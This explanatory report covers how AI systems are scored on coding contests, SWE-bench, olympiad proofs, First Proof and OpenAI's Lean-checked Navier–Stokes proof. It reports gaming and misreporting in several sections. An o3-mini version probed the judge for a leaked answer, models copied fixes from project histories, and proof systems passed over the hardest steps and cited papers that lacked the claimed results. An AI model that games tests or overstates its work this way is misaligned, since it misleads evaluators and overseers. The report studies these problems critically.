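| o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI | 50 selected submissions per problem | 213 points |
| o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI | 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 points |
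| o4-mini, medium effort | One attempt per problem | 1793 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | Ten attempts per problem | 2334 |

o1-ioi's 213 points placed it at the 49th percentile. If allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, which students are not, it would have passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini. Zheng and colleagues measured 2116 for the model's high-effort version. A contestant rated 2719 would finish above one rated 2116 about 97% of the time. OpenAI allowed the model several attempts and a terminal to run its programs before submitting them, while Zheng and colleagues allowed one attempt and no tools. When they gave the medium version ten attempts, its rating was still about 400 points below OpenAI's figure, and they conjecture that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap. Differences in the problems, or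 in how each group chose its submissions, could also explain some of it.

A terminal is useful. OpenAI found that o3 had learned to write a second, slow but simple program and compare the two programs' outputs on small inputs. A slow program that tries every combination of coins would have exposed the mistake at 6.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

Solutions to past contests are public, so a model may have trained on them. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that the best would have won silver at the IOI and gold at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams. The models may have done this partly from memory, whereas the problems in a live contest are new to everyone.

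The ICPC held its 2025 World Finals in Baku in September. According to Huawei (2025), a sponsor, 140 teams took part and St. Petersburg State University won. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* reports that the winning team solved 11 of the 12 problems.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions, according to The Decoder. No human team solved that problem. Google DeepMind (2025) said its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved ten in a total of 677 minutes, which would have put it second. The ICPC adds up the minutes a team takes to reach each accepted solution, plus penalties for wrong submissions, so the total can exceed the contest's five hours.

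TechSpot notes that neither company officially entered, so their places were unofficial. The ICPC's executive director did congratulate Google on "gold-level results" in a statement that Google published.

OpenAI said it had competed under the students' conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same PDF of problems and the same five hours. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

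However, the AI companies and the student teams did not use the same computing setup. In a comment on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog, a reader quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and had used a special AI environment connected to the local judge. The reader added that Google had basically worked in a mirror of the contest. The three students on an ICPC team share one computer, while a company can run many copies of a model at once. Another reader asked what the computing had cost, which the number of solved problems doesn't show.

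The system had more computing power than the students, but it still wrote 12 correct programs within five hours for problems it had never seen. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 as sold to the public could do the same in a single attempt, or that it would have beaten the students on their own computer.

### The contests of 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also runs heuristic contests, in which a perfect answer is out of reach and the judge scores each program on how good its answer is. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, reported that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI had won one of these contests against 804 people. The agent used models from OpenAI and Google, and Sakana AI said taking part cost roughly $1,300.

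OpenAI then won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. A year earlier, its model had not been good enough to enter the algorithmic division. It had come second in the heuristic division, behind Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Even so, Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. In the algorithmic division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

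The IOI took place in Tashkent in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 points out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best student scored 498.27. A Bulgarian news report, 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика*, confirms the student's score, but the model's score comes from its own developers.

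The Nemotron work also shows how much a model's score still depends on the set-up around it. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller model scored 291 points after training. When the researchers added a procedure that wrote several solutions, evaluated them and revised them in rounds, the same model scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

The AtCoder result is the better supported of the two. The organisers ran the contest and gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the closing ceremony, and one of the people it had beaten vouched for the margin. Even a reader who doesn't understand the problems can accept on this evidence that at least one AI system outperforms the best human contestants on contest problems.

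### What medallists found in the failures

A verdict of "Wrong Answer" doesn't show why a program failed, so for LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues brought in olympiad medallists to find out. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests up to April 2025. The Hard tier consisted of problems rated above 3000, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve. With one attempt and no tools, the best model solved 53.5% of the Medium problems, and no model solved any of the Hard ones.

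The medallists went line by line through 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. Compared with the people's programs, o3-mini's had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. The model's programs also failed the worked example in the problem statement in 45 more cases. This last comparison is a little unfair, because o3-mini couldn't run its code, whereas a person can try the example before submitting.

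Models did best on problems that call for known techniques and worst on those that depend on one unexpected insight. Raw pass rates would have hidden some of this pattern because they don't account for difficulty. o4-mini's high-effort version solved 75% of the problems that use "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a more advanced data structure. But the segment-tree problems were far harder, and after adjusting for this, the researchers rated the model 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees.

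They also caught a model trying to get around the judge. In an interactive problem, a program has to find a hidden answer by exchanging messages with the judge. One version of o3-mini wrote a program that checked whether the answer had been left in its input, as happens when contestants are testing hacks.

In the newest contests, the models' ratings dropped, in one case from above 2300 to around 1900. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters may have started choosing tasks that models find hard, to stop people from cheating with them. Contamination could also explain the drop, if the models had trained on the older problems. The researchers tried to avoid contamination by collecting problems as they appeared, before anyone had published a solution. That works only for models trained before then. A 2026 model may well have trained on the 2025 problems and their solutions.

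The study concluded that a large gap remained between models and the best human programmers. The AtCoder finals made that conclusion out of date a year later, and models' scores on the Hard tier also rose. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, reported in 2026 that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 Hard problems.

Even one solved problem shows that the model's success rate is no longer zero, provided the tests are sound and the problem was new to it. But 15 problems are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The interval formula from the GPQA section is unreliable on a set this small. The Wilson interval works better. It includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p. For 5 out of 15, it runs from about 15% to 58%. Another model that solved 8 of 15 would score 20 points higher,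 but the margin of error on that difference would be about ±35 points. A score of zero is also weak evidence, because a model with a 15% chance on each problem would fail all 15 about one time in eleven.

### Software tests that reject good code

An automated contest judge checks only a program's output, so any correct method can pass. Tests for real software often check more than the output, and they can reject code that works.

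SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a fault and the project's code, and has to fix it. The judge then runs tests that the project's own programmers wrote alongside their fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

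- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the description did. The original fix for one of them had repaired three faults, but the task described only one.
- The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

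If those 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6% on the full set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left at most 2.7 percentage points for improvement. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, where overly lenient tests could have let bad fixes pass.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and Google's could do so when given only a task's identification number. A score of 80% could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability.

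OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers counted 249.

This time some of the tests were too lenient. The engineers judged that low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best model had scored 80.3%. By the two counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so even if the model solved all of those, it must also have passed faulty tasks making up at least 8% of the total. It could have passed these by guessing what the tests required, by submitting an incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch,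 or by finding the original fix.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes coding tools and a competing model. The study found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these figures are right, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, but it had received full marks for copying.

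A passed test doesn't show how the model got its answer or what the program will do with untested inputs. It also doesn't show whether the code is secure, or whether another programmer could understand and change it a year later. This hardly matters in a contest, where nobody will use the program again, but in a real project someone has to read the code before relying on it.

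## The International Mathematical Olympiad: proofs marked by people

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language to mark it, whereas a machine can mark a program by running it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has relied on such readers since 1959. Contestants write full proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day.

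### How a proof earns seven points

Each of the six problems is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Before marking begins, the organisers draw up a scheme for each problem listing the points for each step towards a solution, and the leaders of the national teams approve it.

Suppose a problem asks contestants to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, which is far easier than a real IMO problem. The expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. One of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is divisible by 6. A marking scheme might give two points for the factorisation, two for the multiple of 3, two for the even number and one for combining these facts. A contestant who only checks every n from 1 to 100 gets nothing, because examples don't prove the general claim. An answer that gives the factorisation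 and adds "so it is clearly divisible by 6" is harder to mark. One marker might accept it as a full proof with an obvious step left out, while another might give only two points. The scheme is meant to settle such cases the same way for everyone.

The leader and deputy leader of each team read their own students' scripts and decide what marks to ask for. They then meet the coordinators, who are markers appointed by the host country and have read the same scripts, and try to agree on a mark for each one. If they can't, the case goes to more senior coordinators and then, if necessary, to the jury of all the leaders. Leaders have a strong incentive to find points that a stranger would miss, and coordinators keep the marking consistent because they see many teams' attempts at the same problem.

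### Two gold-medal claims in July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of Gemini. Both models scored 35 points, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

Three former IMO medallists engaged by OpenAI marked each of its proofs independently, then agreed on the scores. The contest's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs using the same marking scheme as for the students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the result.

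The gold medal boundary that year was 35 points, according to *Premieră mondială* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, so neither company had a point to spare. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that OpenAI's markers did not have the official marking scheme and that losing one point would have meant silver. He argued that nobody could claim a medal without marks based on that scheme. If each of the five proofs had an independent 5% chance of losing a point under the official scheme, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

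Luong was right about the medal, but the medal boundary depends on how well the students did. A model that solves five problems with one small gap is about as good at mathematics as one that solves them without a gap. Former medallists can judge how good a model is without the official marking scheme, although OpenAI chose these medallists and they knew whose work they were marking.

The companies also disagreed about when they were free to announce their results. Harmonic, another AI company, said the IMO's board had asked participating companies to wait until 28 July so that the students could celebrate first. OpenAI announced its result on the day of the closing ceremony. Its researcher Noam Brown said the company had told one organiser of its plans, and the organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company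 had respected the board's original request and published once it had permission. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI was outside the official process and may never have received the longer request. But official marking takes time, and OpenAI, which did not use it, got the first headlines.

Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with olympiad training can mark them again and point to the exact line where an argument fails. Readers of a FrontierMath score can't do this. OpenAI's proofs are harder to mark because its model wrote in clipped fragments, while Dolinar said the IMO's markers found most of Google's proofs easy to follow.

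Readers can't tell from a published proof how the company got it. If a model writes 100 attempts at a problem and a second model picks the best, the chosen proof looks the same as one written in a single attempt. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computing they had used or whether people had helped. This limit applies to Google's official mark as much as to OpenAI's unofficial one.

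### Perfect scores in Shanghai

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, and seven of its 666 contestants scored the full 42 points. Two Chinese companies said their AI systems had done the same, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, a report in The Standard from the news agency AFP. The systems were Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote. The companies received the problems after the students sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help and the organisers marked the solutions.

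AFP's report quotes both companies but no organiser. Jurnalul also says the organisers marked both sets of proofs, but the statement it quotes comes from Xiaohongshu. No public confirmation like the one Dolinar gave Google in 2025 has come to light. The evidence for the perfect scores is therefore the companies' own accounts of an official result, which the organisers could easily confirm or deny.

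Deedy Das, an investor, reported four more perfect scores after giving the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked these proofs. At least the Anthropic model was therefore marked by AI from its own developer, and models are known to favour their own answers. If all six scores are right, the contest can no longer rank these systems.

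### MathArena and automatic markers

MathArena, a research project that tests models on new contest problems, does its own marking. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), it marked models' proofs on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). That contest publishes no official solutions or marking schemes, so the team wrote its own schemes, drawing on solutions posted on mathematics forums, which its markers verified first. Two people marked each problem independently, following the IMO's model. Most models scored below 5%. MathArena also marked attempts at the 2025 IMO problems, on which the best public model got 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. The companies' gold-level scores that same week came from models the public could not yet use.

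A year later, MathArena had automated part of the marking. For the 2026 USAMO, three LLM judges marked each solution using a marking scheme and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within a point of each other, MathArena used the lowest, because LLM judges tend to be too generous. The team then reviewed every solution by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that small wording problems in the schemes often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with human markers. IMO coordinators and team leaders can resolve such ambiguities by discussing them.

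As with the Arena's voters and experts, raw agreement between automatic and human markers can mislead, here because most model proofs fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) counts six or seven points as a pass. On its sample, a judge that failed every proof unread would agree with the human markers 71.5% of the time. The study therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

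κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 30% of proofs and agree on 85% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, so κ is 0.27/0.42, or about 0.64. A judge that fails every proof has a κ of 0. The same problem arose in *RefGrader* (2025) with 385 solutions graded by MathArena's markers, many of which had scored zero.

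Google DeepMind developed an automatic marker called ProofAutoGrader while preparing for the 2025 IMO. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared its marks with those of human experts on 840 proofs by 14 public models and found a high correlation. The marker's most common mistake was to confuse incorrect solutions with partly correct ones. The researchers still recommend human checks on individual proofs.

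Their advice makes sense because a marker can rank models well while making many mistakes on single proofs. With 60 proofs per model, random errors of about two points each would shift a model's average by only about a quarter of a point. Correlation also doesn't detect generous marking. A marker that gave every proof one point more than the human mark would still correlate perfectly with the human marks, even though one point would have decided between silver and gold in 2025.

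A stricter rule is to accept a proof only when several judges pass it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, requires at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges to pass a proof, and reports that all ten accepted proofs were correct. This is encouraging, but ten proofs are too few to rule out a substantial error rate, and the result doesn't show how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

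### First Proof: research questions with withheld answers

Olympiad problems have short solutions that their setters already know, whereas researchers often work on questions whose answers nobody knows. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published problems that fall between these two kinds. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, each in about five pages or less. They had never put the solutions online or presented them in talks, which largely ruled out contamination.

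The authors posted the answers in encrypted form and released the readable versions on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Encryption keeps the answers secret while people work on the questions. Anyone with the key can also check that the authors did not change the answers afterwards, by comparing the released text with the original file.

The organisers of the first round had not set a marking scheme and did not grade the entries, so mathematicians debated them online. OpenAI said that five of its proofs were likely to be correct and later raised the number to six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports five apparent successes for OpenAI and six for Google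 DeepMind, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the companies may have at least partly solved eight of the ten problems.

Public models did much worse. In the organisers' own tests, they produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. People who linked several models solved one more.

Human help may explain some of the gap. The introduction to Kolda's blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". The introduction calls this a breach of the project's rules, but the organisers had not enforced any rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company's method "leaves a lot to be desired". Google said nobody had intervened in its system's work, but outsiders could not verify this.

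### The rounds with referees

The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves, which removed most of the doubt about human help.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Who marked the proofs | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The entrants | No official markers | 5 or 6 of 10 |
| June 2026 | First Proof | About 30 expert referees | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | 30 expert referees | 9 of 10 |

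*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round. Four systems had 24 hours for ten new problems and produced 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three specialists read each solution as they would a journal submission. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof with a gap still passed, with minor revisions, if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without their checking the repair.

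Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven". Such counts are naturally imprecise when success depends on how much repair a proof needs.

Problem 3 shows what a human marker adds. It involves several biased coins, each of which lands heads with probability p, and whose weights add up to 1. The task is to find every value of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. With two equal weights and p = 0.6, both coins must land heads, which has a probability of only 0.36, so 0.6 fails. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two must land heads, which has a probability of 0.352, so 0.4 fails as well.

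The problem's authors also had only a partial answer, a proof of the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls several public models, missed the idea behind that proof but proved the inequality when p = 1/k for any positive integer k, and when p = 2/k for any integer k ≥ 6. The result for p = 2/k appears to be new. All three referees asked only for minor revisions, whereas a program that compared ProofCouncil's answer with the authors' would have marked it wrong. The referees rejected another system's proof after constructing a counterexample to a lemma it relied on.

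How long a problem had taken people did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. One problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken the people who set it four to five weeks, and a system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. But no system made much progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his working time.

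The referees also found that the systems explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Marking is therefore slow, because much of the text is correct and the mistake is likely to be in a sentence that looks correct too. Abouzaid, quoted in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the round's main findings. The 39 solutions took at least 78 referee reports. At that rate, the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October would need over 1,400 reports.

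For the third round, the organisers changed the scoring to discourage bluffing. Referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for submitting nothing and 0.5 or more counting as correct. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof is worth submitting only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

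First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean, another academic harness, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, so its submissions were no more reliable than Astra's, which were right on seven out of ten.

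ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. But the problems were new, and there were only ten, so the Wilson interval for a score of nine is about 60% to 98%. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of Astra's.

First Proof's organisers controlled the runs and published the referees' reports along with the proofs, two safeguards that the 2025 olympiad claims lacked. The project still depends on the AI industry for some of its money, including donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. The organisers say these donations pay only for scientific and outreach work. The next round is due in January 2027.

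Once a round is over, anyone can try its problems, but the referees no longer mark the results. The developers of Ansatz, another harness, ran it on the October problems after the solutions came out and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. They acknowledge that the model compared only the statements and that its grades are "not proof reviews".

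## The Navier–Stokes proof: checking by software

First Proof needed 30 referees to mark solutions to ten problems. A proof assistant can check a proof without referees, once someone has written it in the assistant's language. In September 2026, OpenAI relied on a proof assistant called Lean when it announced that an AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### What OpenAI claimed

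The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid at a singularity.

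A much simpler equation can break down in the same way. Suppose a quantity y changes at the rate y² − y. The first term makes y grow faster as it gets larger, and the second damps that growth, as viscosity damps motion in a fluid. If y starts at ½, the damping term is larger and y decays toward zero, but if y starts at 2, the growth term is larger and y becomes infinite at time 0.69.

A fluid's speed can become infinite without infinite energy, because the fast region can shrink. If a ball of fluid halves in width and doubles in speed, its volume falls to an eighth and its kinetic energy halves.

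OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* reported on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force, while the fluid's energy stays finite. The singularity is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. The official description contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem.

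| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Allowed | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Repeating | Allowed | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown |

OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize money as a sign of doubt, and questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the prize's terms. That objection fails because C and D explicitly allow a force. The theorem still leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one, because A and C could both be true.

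The figures for how the system found the proof all come from OpenAI. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model working at the same time) reached the result about 88 hours after the company launched the first one. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated $6 million to $10 million from the number of tokens and OpenAI's public prices.

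The 17 hours surprised people who knew how slow formalisation used to be. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, used an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 132,800 hours of human work. That estimate counts hours of labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many agents may have worked at once. The factor of 20 is also a guess, but no team of people could have formalised the paper in a weekend.

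### What Lean checks

A Lean proof is code that derives a theorem from definitions and axioms. A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is small enough for experts to study closely, and people have written separate programs that check the same proofs.

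The kernel takes the axioms as given. Nearly all mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- If a collection is not empty, you can pick a member of it.
- If you decide to treat certain objects as the same, Lean treats them as equal.

An author can add axioms to Lean's three standard ones. Someone who added "the Navier–Stokes equations can break down" as an axiom could prove the theorem in one line. Lean also has a placeholder called sorry, which lets an author leave a gap in a proof. A reader can detect both with a single command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which formalises a much older result about the Navier–Stokes equations, includes such a list, showing the three standard axioms and no gaps. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements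 of the prize problems, accepts a solution only if it passes the same test.

The command can't show whether the definitions and the theorem mean what the author intended. "Smooth", "force" and "solution" all need definitions in Lean, and a mistake in any of them changes the meaning of the theorem. The kernel would still accept the proof, because it checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. A person has to compare the theorem statement, and every definition it depends on, with the original problem.

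OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository of its Lean files, has instructions for checking the proof with a tool called Comparator. The tool tests whether a proof establishes a statement kept in a separate file, so a reader can read that file closely and skip the proof. This saves a lot of reading, because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

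Code "compiles" when Lean accepts it. The Erdős–Straus conjecture on splitting 4/n into three fractions, which no one had proved when Epoch AI put it in its test of unsolved problems, shows how little that can mean. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
theorem erdos_straus : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 →
  ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

In words, for every natural number n above 2, there are different natural numbers x, y and z, all above 0, such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. This looks like the real conjecture but is much easier to prove, because Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. If n is 5 or more, 4/n equals 0, as do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. If n is 3 or 4, 4/n equals 1, and choosing 1, 2 and 3 gives 1 = 1 + 0 + 0. A student could prove this version in a few lines. To state the real conjecture,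 the author has to tell Lean to treat the numbers as fractions, which takes only a few more characters.

Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes problem itself in January 2026. After an entrepreneur claimed to be close to a Lean proof, members of a Lean forum examined the formal statement he said he was using (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman, 2026). The statement recorded how long a solution lasts as a real number, but required that number to be infinity for a solution that lasts forever. No real number is infinite, so a short proof showed that no solution could meet this requirement.

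The other half of the statement, about breakdown, was also flawed, because it let the solver choose the region of space in which the equations had to hold. One forum member, Mirek Olšák, chose an empty region, where every equation holds because there are no points at which it could fail. Any solution could then last longer, so no solution ever broke down. His proof compiled, and he posted it as a joke solution to the Millennium problem.

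### Where the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI published a Lean proof and a 166-page paper. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that in at least two places the Lean proof is not a translation of the paper, although many readers had assumed it was.

The first difference is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns an operation that takes a function F and finds another function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds m derivatives of the new function in terms of the derivatives of F. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean version uses m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker.

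The paper's version follows from a short argument. You can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. The operation can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about |k|. The four extra derivatives of F contribute a factor of |k|⁻⁴, which leaves |k|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³, or 1/r², over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That sum is finite, so the paper's stronger bound appears to be right. The Lean code uses a sum with |k|⁻⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. The Lean proof works with this weaker bound, so the final theorem doesn't need the stronger one.

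The second difference is more fundamental. One step in proving that two solutions must be identical bounds an effect of pressure within a region of radius R. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities there, and let A measure how sharply that difference varies from place to place. C is a constant that does not depend on R.

| Source | Upper bound on the pressure effect |
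|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

The last terms of the two bounds agree, but only the Lean bound contains A, and Bastounis and colleagues found no way to turn one into the other. The arguments also differ, since the paper relies on a theorem it cites from the literature while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact. This may be because the cited theorem would itself have needed a long proof in Lean. Lean has therefore checked neither this bound in the paper nor the argument for it.

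The researchers found the discrepancies by comparing the two proofs by hand. GPT-6 Astra reported the same ones after about three minutes on each, but the researchers had told it which passages worried them, so it might not have found the discrepancies unprompted. The result still suggests that models could do some of the work of comparing a paper with its Lean version.

### Why a translation can change the proof

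When a model translates a proof into Lean, it usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and it may change the argument in the process. Code that compiles therefore doesn't confirm that the original proof was correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and its code compiled.

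This helps if the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Checking whether a written proof is right requires a faithful translation, in which every definition, claim and step matches the original.

The researchers also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The statement makes sense only if such an n exists, and no program can decide this for every possible equation. Even a machine that could always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do, could not decide it in every case.

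Lean will accept a translation anyway. The equation x + y = n, for example, always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no n without a solution, and r does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

This argument rules out a translator that translates every possible text correctly, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. A translator could also decline the cases it can't settle, as a careful human would.

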